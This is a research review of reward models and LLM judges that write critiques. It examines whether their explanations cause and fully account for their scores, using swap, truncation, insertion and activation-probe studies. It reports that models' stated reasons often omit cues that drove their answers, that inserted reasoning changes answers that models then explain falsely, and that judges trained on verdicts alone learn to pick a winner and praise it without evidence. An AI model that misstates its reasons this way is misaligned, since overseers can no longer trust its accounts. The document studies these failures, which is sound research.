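LatentRM reached a rank correlation of 0.712 on held-out examples, 82.8% on RM-Bench and 72.1% on PPE, better than both the scalar and the generative model on all three. But most of this improvement comes from combining a trace with a scalar score. A simpler hybrid, which rewarded traces for ranking the answers correctly and trained the scalar copy separately, reached 0.706, 81.7% and 71.9%. Each model was trained only once, so the remaining differences could be due to chance.

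Both hybrids did well, which suggests that part of the generative model's weakness came from turning its critique into a written number. On short programs, LatentRM scored 61.6%, compared with 50.0% for the generative model. It also often ranked answers correctly when the scores written in its trace were wrong. The scalar model still did better at judging whether answers followed instructions (64.1% to 55.4%) and on RM-Bench's easiest comparisons (86.7% to 83.5%).

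Each judgment takes more compute than one from a comparable generative model, because the method writes a full trace and then runs a second model over it. Training also takes a lot of compute, with eight traces of up to 8,192 tokens for every example.

### What developers disclose

Several large developers have published detailed methods for training reward models to write critiques. The J1 paper comes from Meta, and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* comes mainly from Alibaba's Qwen team. DeepSeek applied its training method to models larger than 27 billion parameters, and reported that sampling more critiques could improve results more than using a larger model. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek also used critiques in its 2025 mathematics model, DeepSeekMath-V2, where a second verifier penalizes critiques that report errors that aren't there.

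These papers report base models, training data and benchmark results. They are evidence that the companies' researchers take the approach seriously, but we can't infer from them which reward models the companies used to train the assistants they released.

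## Tests of whether the explanation determines the score

Writing critiques can make a reward model more accurate, but that doesn't show how the critiques and scores are connected. The model could choose a score from the answer alone and then write a critique to justify it. Its score could also follow the critique closely, even though the critique leaves out a cue that influenced both.

Three properties separate these cases. Agreement means the critique supports the score. Causation means a different critique would have changed the score. Completeness means the critique mentions everything that influenced the score.

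Suppose a judge that favors long answers calls one "thorough" and gives it an 8, but would have given it a 5 after writing a critical comment. Its critique agrees with the score and helped cause it, but is incomplete because it doesn't mention length. Another judge might give its score first and then truthfully explain that length determined it. That explanation is complete but had no effect on the score. Of agreement, causal influence and completeness, completeness is the closest to faithfulness and the hardest to test.

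### Two paths from the answer to the score

An answer can influence an explain-first judge's score by two paths:

answer → score

answer → critique → score

The judge still has the whole answer in its input when it gives the score, so the answer can affect the score directly as well as through the critique. Ordinary benchmarks measure only the combined effect. To separate the two effects, researchers have to change the critique while keeping the answer fixed, and vice versa.

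A swap test measures how much a judge's score depends on its critique and how much on the work being judged. Suppose a judge scores two proofs from 1 to 10. Proof A is correct, and the judge writes in critique a that every step follows. Proof B contains an error, and the judge writes in critique b that the third step divides by zero. The researcher pastes each critique after each proof, where the judge would have written its own, and records the mean score for each of the four pairings.

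| | With critique a | With critique b |
|---|---|---|
| Proof A | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Proof B | 7.0 | 3.5 |

With its own critiques, the judge gives A 8.0 and B 3.5, a gap of 4.5. If m(y, c) is the mean score for proof y with critique c, the gap splits into

m(A, a) − m(B, b) = [m(A, a) − m(A, b)] + [m(A, b) − m(B, b)] = 3.5 + 1.0.

Changing the critique accounts for 3.5 points of the gap and changing the proof for 1.0, so this judge relies mostly on its critique. It even gives the flawed proof a 7.0 when the critique calls it sound. Another judge might score 8.0 and 7.5 in the first row and 4.0 and 3.5 in the second. Its normal scores would be the same, but the critique would account for only 0.5 points of the gap.

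Real effects may not add up so neatly, because a judge may disregard a critique that plainly misdescribes the answer. Replacement text therefore has to be believable. *RFEval* (2026), which tests reasoning models in general, used OpenAI's o3 to write flawed reasoning that led to a particular wrong answer. GPT-5 checked that the steps were coherent and the flaw was subtle enough to fool a non-expert, and then people reviewed the results.

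Editing a critique gives more detailed evidence than replacing it, because a researcher can reverse a single claim, such as whether a proof's third step is valid, and see whether the score changes. If the critique ends with "this proof deserves a 3", the judge may just copy the number, so deleting such statements helps show whether the reasons themselves affect the score.

In a truncation test, the researcher cuts the critique short and makes the judge score the answer immediately. If the score is the same with half the critique as with all of it, the judge didn't need the second half to reach that score. A different critique could still change the score, and swapping critiques tests for this. For example, the judge in the table might give proof B a 3.5 with no critique at all but a 7.0 with critique a.

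In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic truncated and edited a model's reasoning on general question-answering tasks. Reasoning changed the model's final answer less than 10% of the time on three of eight sets of questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems. A judge's reliance on its critique may vary just as much between tasks, so a swap test on proofs is weak evidence about chat.

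None of these tests shows why the judge wrote a particular critique. If an answer's length leads the judge to praise it, and the praise leads to a high score, swapping critiques will show that the critique strongly affects the score but won't detect the influence of length. To detect that, researchers need to change the length and check both the score and the critique.

### Coherent reasons for wrong verdicts

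Agreement is the easiest property to measure because it only requires reading the critique. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a human annotator chose the better answer or declared a tie on five criteria, including truthfulness and overall quality, and wrote reasons. Twelve language models judged the same pairs, and in some conditions they wrote a rationale before each verdict.

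The researchers then had people read 390 of the judges' rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu and work out which verdict each one supported, without seeing the question or the answers. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the readers inferred that verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%. Most of the rest were unclear. A coherent rationale therefore doesn't indicate that the verdict is correct.

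Some of this agreement is trivial, because a rationale may state which answer is better. When Mikhailov and colleagues masked such statements, an automatic classifier still recovered the judge's wrong verdict from 59.0% of rationales and the correct one from 22.5%, so the remaining reasons tended to support the judge's choice. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from one annotator's choice, which a second person reviewed, so some of these verdicts may be defensible on a criterion such as naturalness.

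Asking for rationales also had mixed effects on the verdicts. The researchers measured macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies wins for each answer and ties. When judges assessed each criterion in a separate prompt, rationales lowered macro-F1 by an average of 1.5 points, with the largest drop on truthfulness (4.6 points). When judges assessed all five criteria together, rationales raised it by 1.4 points. But much of this gain came from three weak judges that often failed to give a readable verdict and failed less often when asked for rationales. Six of the other nine judges did worse with rationales.

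### People who explain choices they did not make

Human explanations can also agree with a choice without revealing what caused it. Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When explaining their choice, they talked about the quality of the stockings and never mentioned position, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly.

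This resembles the test for position bias in judges and raises the same problem of deciding what counts as the cause. Newell and Shanks object that position may have mattered only indirectly. If shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and switched to each new pair unless it seemed worse, they were judging quality. Their explanation would then be accurate about the comparison they made but incomplete, because it left out their rule for breaking ties.

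In a 2005 experiment on what they called choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces. Participants pointed to the face they found more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the switches. Some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

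Hall and his colleagues later repeated the experiment in a supermarket with jam and tea. Shoppers tasted or smelled two varieties, chose one, and then explained their choice while sampling what was presented as the same variety. When the researchers had secretly swapped the varieties, shoppers noticed no more than a third of the time.

When people explained a switched choice by citing features of the face they hadn't chosen, their explanations could not have described what caused the original choice. This shows that people can give convincing reasons without knowing the cause, though it doesn't prove that they also invent their reasons for ordinary choices. A judge that prints its score first is in a similar position when it writes its explanation. The equivalent experiment would be to replace the printed score and see whether the judge's explanation supports the new one.

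### Influences that explanations leave out

Researchers found a similar problem in language models before they tested judges for it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). Models often moved toward the answer that the cue suggested. The researchers checked 426 explanations for such answers, and only one mentioned the cue. In 2025, a team at Anthropic found that reasoning models mentioned such cues more often but still usually left them out. When they had used a cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

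Judges of recorded speech show the same gap. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found that changing a recording's volume affected judges' verdicts, but words such as "loud" and "quiet" never appeared in the rationales checked from one judge. Those rationales mentioned naturalness and other general qualities instead. Four judges mentioned repetition more often, in 5.7% to 27.9% of their rationales. A developer who read these rationales to debug a reward model would probably miss the effect of volume.

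Some explanations do mention the cue. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges that preferred answers with citations consistently described those answers as better supported or easier to verify. However, judges sometimes mentioned the citations when they declared a tie. Mentioning a cue shows that the judge detected it, but not that it affected the verdict.

This makes completeness hard to score automatically. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it, so searching for the hint's wording overestimates faithfulness. The paper instead used a language model to look for statements that the hint had influenced the answer. gpt-oss-20b agreed with human annotations 80% of the time, but only 36% of the statements it flagged were real admissions. GPT-4o agreed 87% of the time, and 80% of the statements it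 flagged were real admissions. The paper also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, so a missing mention doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful.

### False labels on equivalent texts

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple measured how irrelevant labels influenced five small judges, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Most tests used pairs of summaries that the same language model had written of the same document. Two people compared 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The judges saw each pair both without labels and with labels that attributed one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional program. The second label was false, and neither label was a reason to prefer one summary.

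The researchers compared three procedures. In the basic one, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, the researchers told the judge to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the evidence-first procedure, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations. It then scored the summaries from the notes, which it could no longer change, before giving a verdict. The table pools their counts for the five judges, with 1,000 comparisons per judge.

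| Procedure | Chose the summary labeled "LLM", without and with labels (%) | Ties, without and with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50.6 → 92.2 | 0 → 0 |
| Criteria | 14.5 → 78.6 | 76.3 → 14.4 |
| Evidence first | 5.4 → 5.8 | 89.3 → 88.7 |

Telling the judges to use criteria helped only when the summaries were unlabeled. In that case they recognized most pairs as ties, but when labels were added, they usually found a reason to prefer the summary labeled "LLM". Having the judges record evidence first almost eliminated this preference. Even among the few pairs that weren't ties, their choices stayed close to an even split.

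The evidence-first judges called 82% to 94% of unlabeled pairs a tie, which was correct for these summaries. But the test can't show whether they would still recognize a better summary when the difference was small, which a judge used in reinforcement learning must be able to do.

The comparison also changes two things at once. In the printed prompts for the basic and criteria procedures, the verdict comes before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't have caused the shift in verdicts under those prompts. The evidence-first procedure requires quotations and also puts the reasons before the verdict, so the gain could come from either change.

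Labels changed some explanations even when the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues measured whether an explanation's wording was closer to a description of the favored label or of the other one. With misleading labels, about 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama's moved toward the favored label, compared with at most about 10% for the other three judges. The paper also reports that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those values don't fit its formula, (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, because changes that large would require the explanations to have almost opposite meanings.

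It is less clear whether judges responded to the content of the labels. When the researchers reversed the labels, most judges still chose the same candidate according to the paper's counts, but other parts of the paper describe a shift the other way. An uninformative badge also shifted verdicts, in one direction for four judges and in the other for Qwen2.5-7B. The results establish that the judges were sensitive to labels, but not that they consistently preferred work attributed to a language model.

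### What a faithful explanation should do

Tapwal and colleagues start from a formal definition of faithfulness:

P(r | X, e) = P(r | X).

Here r is the verdict, X is the relevant evidence in the texts, and e is the explanation. The equation requires that, once we know the evidence, the explanation adds no information about the verdict. But an explain-first judge writes its critique so that it can affect the verdict. A judge that finds an arithmetic error while writing its critique and lowers its score violates the definition, while one that ignores its critique could satisfy it.

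Even a truthful explanation can fail the test if it is written after the verdict. Suppose a judge finds two answers equally good, picks one at random, and reports which it picked. The verdict can be determined from the explanation but not from the evidence alone, so the two sides of the equation differ.

Their experiments avoid this problem by testing cue invariance instead. If C is an irrelevant cue, such as a label, then a cue-invariant judge satisfies

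P(r | X, C) = P(r | X),

and measurable features of its explanations also stay the same on average. This allows the critique to affect the verdict, as long as the label affects neither. It is a useful test of robustness, but not of honesty. A judge that openly wrote "I chose this summary because of its label" would fail both parts, while one that concealed the label's influence on its verdict might fail only the first. The researchers themselves describe cue invariance as necessary for reliable explanations but not sufficient.

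### Inserting text into the reasoning

The most direct evidence of causation comes from experiments that change a model's reasoning. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 requests for which one item, such as Albert Einstein, almost always appeared. At the start of the model's reasoning trace, they inserted a sentence telling the model to leave that item out. Some insertions gave a plausible reason, such as that propagandists had misused Einstein's name. Others gave an extreme one, such as hatred of humans.

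Afterward, the researchers asked the model why the item was missing. The table shows how often the item appeared in the list and how often the model's reply acknowledged the inserted reason.

| Model | Item appears: no insertion (%) | Extreme reason (%) | Plausible reason (%) | Acknowledges extreme reason (%) | Acknowledges plausible reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
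| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The inserted text clearly affected the lists, so the traces helped determine the models' answers. The models' later explanations were mostly incomplete and often gave unrelated reasons for omitting Einstein, such as a wish to represent different fields. These explanations resemble those in the choice-blindness experiments, except that here the researchers knew what had caused the omission.

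Hao and colleagues say they asked the follow-up question in all 30,000 cases with an insertion, which would include those where the item still appeared. This could make DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rates too low, since it often kept the item, but it can't explain the low rates for Qwen3-8B, which rarely kept it.

A judge might rely less on its critique than these models relied on the inserted text. The insertions were commands to leave something out, whereas a critique gives reasons for a score. The lists also had no correct answer that could lead a model to disregard the insertion. A judge whose critique misdescribes a step in a proof can still read the step itself, so a swap test on real judgments could find a much smaller effect.

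In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) also changed models' reasoning, on questions that can elicit social stereotypes. Biased reasoning and biased answers were only moderately correlated, below 0.6 in most cases. Yet inserting unbiased reasoning reduced bias in all five models tested, and inserting biased reasoning increased it. Reasoning can therefore influence an answer even when the two often don't match.

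People also respond to reasons they didn't write. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), annotators rated how plausible answers to questions were, with or without arguments generated by a language model. An argument against the correct answer lowered its average rating by more than one point. This is in effect a swap test on people, and it shows that a persuasive critique can make a judgment worse even when the reader can see the answer.

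Reversing a judge's criterion can leave its verdict unchanged. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept medical conversations and answers fixed but reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict should have reversed too, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Still, a critique that cites a criterion doesn't show that the criterion determined the verdict.

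### Verdicts already settled in the prose

A judge's verdict may be mostly settled by the time it finishes its critique. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied judges that had to reason first and then say whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. In 279 responses from gpt-oss-120b, the printed verdict always had a probability of at least 0.99998. In the 57 cases where the benchmark labeled the evidence conflicting but the model judged the claim supported or refuted, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely next tokens.

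Xu concludes that the model's explanation already contained the verdict and that the verdict token only repeated it, which is an extreme form of sharpening.

The observation shows how strongly the final token follows the text, but not what determined the text. The model may have reached its conclusion by working through the evidence, or it may have favored a verdict from the start and then written an argument for it. Truncating the reasoning before it states a conclusion would help distinguish these possibilities. The finding also comes from a single model.

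Another of Xu's experiments shows that a judge can write down relevant evidence and still rule against it. Four judges first listed the evidence for and against each claim, then gave a verdict with the list available to them. The table compares this method with the usual prompt.

| Judge | Took a side when evidence conflicted (%) | Called one-sided evidence conflicting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3 → 18.0 | 9.0 → 20.0 |
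| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2 → 22.1 | 5.1 → 8.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3 → 38.9 | 4.0 → 4.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6 → 25.0 | 18.0 → 13.0 |

Listing the evidence changed some verdicts, which supports the claim that the explanation affects the verdict. But when GPT-5.6 Terra still took a side on conflicting evidence, its own list included evidence against that side in 18 of 27 cases. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 5 in 23 of 33 cases. A swap test on such a list might find that adding or removing an item often doesn't change the verdict.

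GPT-5.6 Terra improved, but it also called one-sided evidence conflicting more often. When judging summaries, the evidence-first judges similarly declared many ties. In both experiments, writing evidence down first may partly have made judges less likely to pick a side, which is different from making them better at choosing.

Taking a side despite contrary evidence isn't always a mistake, since some evidence is stronger. Xu relies on the benchmark's labels for which cases truly conflict. In an attempt to check those labels, two reviewers agreed on only 10 of 20 claims when choosing among five labels. The comparison between prompts is more reliable than the error rates.

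### Reading a judge's activations

Researchers can also look for influences on a verdict inside the network. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict which answer people preferred. The probes used activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. On a benchmark where the worse answer looks better on the surface, the verdicts of 50 judges matched human labels 45.6% of the time on average, while the probes reached 84.6%.

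Length alone predicts the label well on this benchmark, so a probe could succeed just by learning that shorter answers win. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, accuracy fell to 68.6%, well above the 50.7% that probes reached on shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore contained information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect. The probes' advantage nearly disappeared on JudgeBench, where length is a poor predictor of which answer is correct, and they had no advantage on two tasks where single answers were scored against a rubric.

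A probe's success doesn't show that the judge used the information the probe found. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between information that a probe can read, activations that change the verdict when edited, and information that the judge uses. They establish the first two but not the third. The same limit applies to *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), in which activations before the verdict predicted whether four judges would change their verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped.

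The editing experiments give stronger evidence about what influences a verdict. In 41 judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram could typically change the verdict by editing activations 58% of the way through the network, but their method for reading the verdict directly didn't succeed until about 91% of the way through. Disabling a small set of components reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, while disabling randomly chosen components reduced it by about 3%.

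These edits locate a cause that a critique might never mention. But the experiments examined only verdicts, so they don't show whether position bias changes what a judge writes in its critique or affects the verdict directly. Researchers could test this by disabling the same components only while the judge writes its critique, and then only while it gives its score.

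## Comparing a judge's reasons with human reasons

Swapping or truncating a critique can show whether it affected the score, but not whether its reasons were good. One way to check the reasons is to compare them with those of people who judged the same answers. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure called rationale consistency, then trained reward models to score higher on it.

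### Matching the two lists

The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which expert annotators explain in writing why they prefer one answer to another. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 items, divided equally among general conversation, code, STEM subjects and multilingual tasks. A written explanation may contain several reasons or none, so they had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments on each item into single, specific points. It also merged duplicates and dropped comments that contradicted each other or gave no evidence, such as "The response is perfectly helpful." This left three to seven human reasons per item, with an average of 4.37.

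Before giving a verdict, the judge lists its reasons from most to least important. Every judge must list the same number of reasons, such as five. Another language model then compares each human reason i with each judge's reason j and gives the pair a score s_ij from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means the judge made the same point, including its key conditions. A reason that calls an answer illogical without saying where gets a 0.

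Each reason can take part in only one match, so a judge can't earn credit several times for one broad remark. The item's total is the highest sum that any such matching π allows:

S = max_π Σ_{(i,j)∈π} s_ij.

Suppose a judge's first reason matches human reason 1 with a score of 1 and human reason 2 with a score of 0.75, while its second reason matches only human reason 1, with a score of 0.5. Pairing the first reason with human reason 1 gives a total of 1, because the second reason is left unmatched. Pairing the first reason with human reason 2 lets the second match human reason 1, which gives the best total, 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25.

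Rationale consistency divides each total by the number of human reasons, n, and averages over the N items:

RC = (1/N) Σ_k S_k / n_k.

If the item in the example had four human reasons, it would contribute 1.25 / 4, or about 0.31.

The measure is the fraction of human reasons that the judge recovers, and nothing else the judge writes affects the score. A judge that gave all four human reasons and a false one would still score 1.

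### One verdict, two sets of reasons

One item asks for "powerful ads for Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a limit of 100. Answer A offers four slogans with hashtags. Answer B offers three, labeled in a heading as under 100 characters. The annotators preferred B because A never names the product, uses hashtags, and goes over the limit. They also faulted B for leaving out the idea of playing in advance.

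OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 gave three of the four human reasons: the missing name, the broken limit and B's omission. o3-mini gave none of them and instead praised B for its emoji, for labeling each option and for stating that the ads were under 100 characters, apparently without checking whether they were.

Wang and colleagues compared 19 models in this way. The best ones, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored only about 0.4. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 agreed with the human verdicts about as often as these models did but recovered clearly fewer of the human reasons. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its consistency was almost 50% lower. All 19 models date from before February 2026, so newer ones may do better.

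Replacing Qwen-Plus with DeepSeek-R1 as the matching model gave almost identical scores (R² = 0.983). GPT-5 wrote out the human reasons in its own words, which might favor GPT-5 and related models. A second test partly addresses this concern, using 207 pairs of creative writing, different annotators, and Gemini 3 Flash instead of GPT-5 to tidy their comments. It ranked the models in a similar order (rank correlation of 0.85).

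Wang and colleagues call a judge like o3-mini deceptively aligned, by which they mean only that it reaches right verdicts for wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually describes a model that behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later, but nothing in the experiment suggests an intention to deceive. Even "wrong reasons" may be too strong, because o3-mini reasons privately before it replies, and its visible list of reasons could be a poor summary of what led to the verdict.

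### Rewarding verdicts, reasons or both

To find out what training does to a judge's reasons, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 14 and 30 billion parameters on HelpSteer3 by reinforcement learning. One version of each model earned 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The other version had that reward multiplied by a second one for its reasons,

R_rationale = (1/n) Σ_j P(j) · I(j).

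Here I(j) is 1 if the judge's jth reason matches a human reason and 0 otherwise, and P(j) is the share of its first j reasons that match. If there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the matches come fourth and fifth, the score is only 0.16. The formula therefore rewards putting the important reasons first. Because the two rewards are multiplied, the total is zero if the verdict is wrong or if no reasons match.

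| | Before training | Verdict reward only | Verdict × reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing (%) | 17.8 | 62.0 | 0.05 |

Training on verdicts alone moved the judge's reasons further from the human ones. Both versions learned to choose the right answer equally fast, but the verdict-only judge gradually stopped citing evidence. It more often wrote remarks such as "Response B is more detailed", or said that code contained a logical error without locating it. Wang and colleagues infer that it often picked a winner first and then praised it. They think this happens because checking evidence takes effort and barely changes the reward, which the judge can often earn without checking.

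Part of the pattern may arise because the researchers told GPT-5 to keep only points about problems when building the human lists. A judge that shifted from finding faults to praising strengths would then match fewer points, even if its praise was accurate. But fault-only lists can't fully explain the decline, since consistency fell even further on creative writing, where the lists also include strengths. The improvement from rewarding reasons is more doubtful, because consistency rose by 0.121 on HelpSteer3 but by only 0.014 on creative writing. Much of what the judge learned may be specific to the kind of list it trained on.

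The reward for reasons also made verdicts more accurate. Compared with the verdict-only version, the 30-billion-parameter model gained 6.3 points on JudgeBench (22 of the 350 pairs) and 2.2 on RM-Bench. The smaller model gained 9.1 and 3.1 points. On JudgeBench, the larger model's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 95.2% on coding pairs but stayed at 82.1% in mathematics. JudgeBench's answers are objectively right or wrong, so the judge did more than learn the annotators' tastes. But it also learned from the annotators' explanations, which the verdict-only judge did not have. The experiment shows that human reasons are useful training data, but it doesn't separate the value of that extra information from the value of rewarding good reasoning.

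Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only for its reasons, and it then gave verdicts that contradicted them. A judge can evidently learn to write the reasons people give without using them to reach its verdict.

They trained a policy with each version of the larger judge, starting from the same model, and tested both policies on the second version of Arena-Hard.

| Policy | Hard prompts (%) | Creative writing (%) |
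|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.6 | 41.1 |
| Trained with the verdict-only judge | 19.1 | 62.0 |
| Trained with the judge rewarded for reasons too | 21.2 | 69.1 |

The confidence intervals for the two trained policies overlap on hard prompts but not on creative writing. Wang and colleagues suggest that writing prompts often contain constraints, such as word limits and required elements, that a careless judge doesn't check, as in the advertisement example.

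### Checking reasons without a human list

Few preference datasets include written human reasons, so *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to score a judge's reasons without human reasons to compare them with. It treats the judge's reasons as a decision certificate, an argument that should be enough to support the verdict, and scores it from 0 to 1 on three properties.

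Soundness measures whether the claims are true and the inferences valid. Language models check each claim against the answers, and a conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it rests on. Coverage measures how many important issues the judge addresses correctly. GPT-4o-mini lists up to six of these issues from the question and both answers, without access to the judge's reasons.

The third property, decision support, measures whether the verified claims are enough to establish the verdict. Each criterion k has a weight w_k, and the weights add up to 1. The verified claims limit the comparison on that criterion to a range from L_k to U_k, where 1 means answer A is better and −1 means answer B is. If the judge says nothing verifiable about a criterion, the range stays at −1 to 1. With v = 1 for a verdict in favor of A and v = −1 for B, the guaranteed margin is

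M = v Σ_k w_k (L_k + U_k)/2 − Σ_k w_k (U_k − L_k)/2,

and decision support is (1 + M)/2. The second term assumes the worst about everything the judge left open.

For code and STEM questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a judge picks A and establishes that A is better on the first two criteria, but doesn't mention the others. Decision support is 0.65 and the margin is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, so A wins even if B is better on both remaining criteria. If the judge had established only that A is better on correctness, the margin would be 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, so the verdict would not be guaranteed.

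The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three property scores, so a high score on one property can't fully make up for a low score on another. In one example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² meters. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours, while answer B gives about five minutes because of a conversion error. Two sampled judgments chose A. One identified the conversion error and scored 0.98. The other called B's five minutes "factually correct" and preferred A mainly for its presentation. It scored 0.23 for soundness and 0.50 for coverage, but 1 for decision support because its stated conclusions favored A. Its overall score was 0.49.

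A reward based only on the verdict would be the same for these two judgments. Sun and colleagues instead used such pairs as training data. For each of about 12,000 HelpSteer3 items, they sampled three judgments from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to prefer correct judgments to wrong ones. When all eight verdicts were correct, they trained the models to prefer well-supported judgments to poorly supported ones.

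Checking reasons as well as verdicts during training raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 63.3% to 67.0% for Llama and from 73.5% to 76.2% for Qwen, compared with training on the same data using verdicts alone. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 42.6% for Llama and from 48.3% to 52.0% for Qwen. These gains don't depend on human explanations, which suggests that checking reasons is useful for more than bringing in human knowledge. Some of the judgments came from GPT-4o, but the verdict-only models drew on the same pool.

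The trained judge's reasons also matched human ones more closely, with the score on Wang and colleagues' 1,000 items rising from 0.206 before training to 0.262. This score uses the ordered measure from their reward formula, so it isn't comparable with the consistency of 0.372 in the earlier table. Without the pairs in which both verdicts were correct, the score was 0.221.

Sun and colleagues then edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, and checked whether the judge's reasons changed to match. Training raised the share of cases in which they did from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen. The reasons therefore respond to the content of the answers. Because the test changed the answers and not the reasons, it doesn't show whether the reasons affect the verdict, and Sun and colleagues say they have not established faithfulness.

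The automatic checks are also fallible. When the researchers inserted invented evidence into judgments, the overall score dropped noticeably in 89.5% of cases, but when they removed important supporting points, it did so in only 67.4%. The score also wrongly fell for 16.5% of judgments to which they had added a truthful point in favor of the losing answer. GPT-4o-mini's lists of important issues contained only about 29% of the issues that human annotators had raised, and GPT-4o's contained 30%. A judge can therefore get a perfect coverage score while missing most of the issues the annotators raised.

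### Extending a few human critiques to more data

EnGRICH, by Li and colleagues, combines the two approaches by using human critiques where they exist and learning to imitate them elsewhere. Of the 60,000 pairs of answers in its training data, 12,000 come with human critiques and the rest only with a preferred answer.

A helper model learns from the human critiques to write a short checklist of points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A second helper compares the judge's critique with the checklist and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the critique's quality is

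q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

An incorrect point lowers a critique's score more than a missing one. A critique with three matched points, one missing and one incorrect scores 6 / 9, or 0.67. The reward is 1 + 0.5q for a correct verdict, where q is the critique's score, and 0 for a wrong one. In this example, a correct verdict would get 1.33. Unlike in Wang and colleagues' method, a correct verdict always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, so an original but valid critique still gets some reward.

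If the judge gets all eight attempts at a pair wrong, the attempts receive equal rewards and it learns nothing from them. EnGRICH then shows the judge one of its failed critiques with the marked checklist and has it try again, without revealing the right answer. The judge needs the helpers only during training.

The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks for judges built on two base models. Li and colleagues also trained judges with their own version of Wang and colleagues' method, which can use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. The last two rows show the effect of removing parts of EnGRICH, a test they ran only on the larger model.

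| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Verdicts only, 60,000 pairs | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Wang and colleagues' method, 12,000 pairs | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| EnGRICH, 60,000 pairs | 69.2 | 70.3 |
| EnGRICH, critique feedback on the 12,000 pairs only | – | 67.4 |
| EnGRICH, checklist writer fixed after learning from human critiques | – | 66.7 |

Wang and colleagues' method did no better than training on verdicts alone, but it had only a fifth of the data. In their own experiment, Wang and colleagues gave both versions the same pairs. The new result could be read as a failure to reproduce theirs, or equally as a sign that human reasons made each pair more useful.

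The last two rows show two changes that each erased EnGRICH's whole advantage over verdict-only training. One limited critique feedback to the pairs with human critiques, and the other stopped the checklist writer from learning after it had studied those critiques. In the full method, the checklist writer keeps learning during the judge's training. On pairs without human critiques, it earns rewards for checklists on which critiques with correct verdicts score higher than those with wrong ones. The checklists may therefore come to contain whatever predicts the preferred answer, whether or not a person would have mentioned it. Li and colleagues do report better results as the number of human critiques rises from zero to 12,000, so the critiques help, but the gains don't come from human reasons alone.

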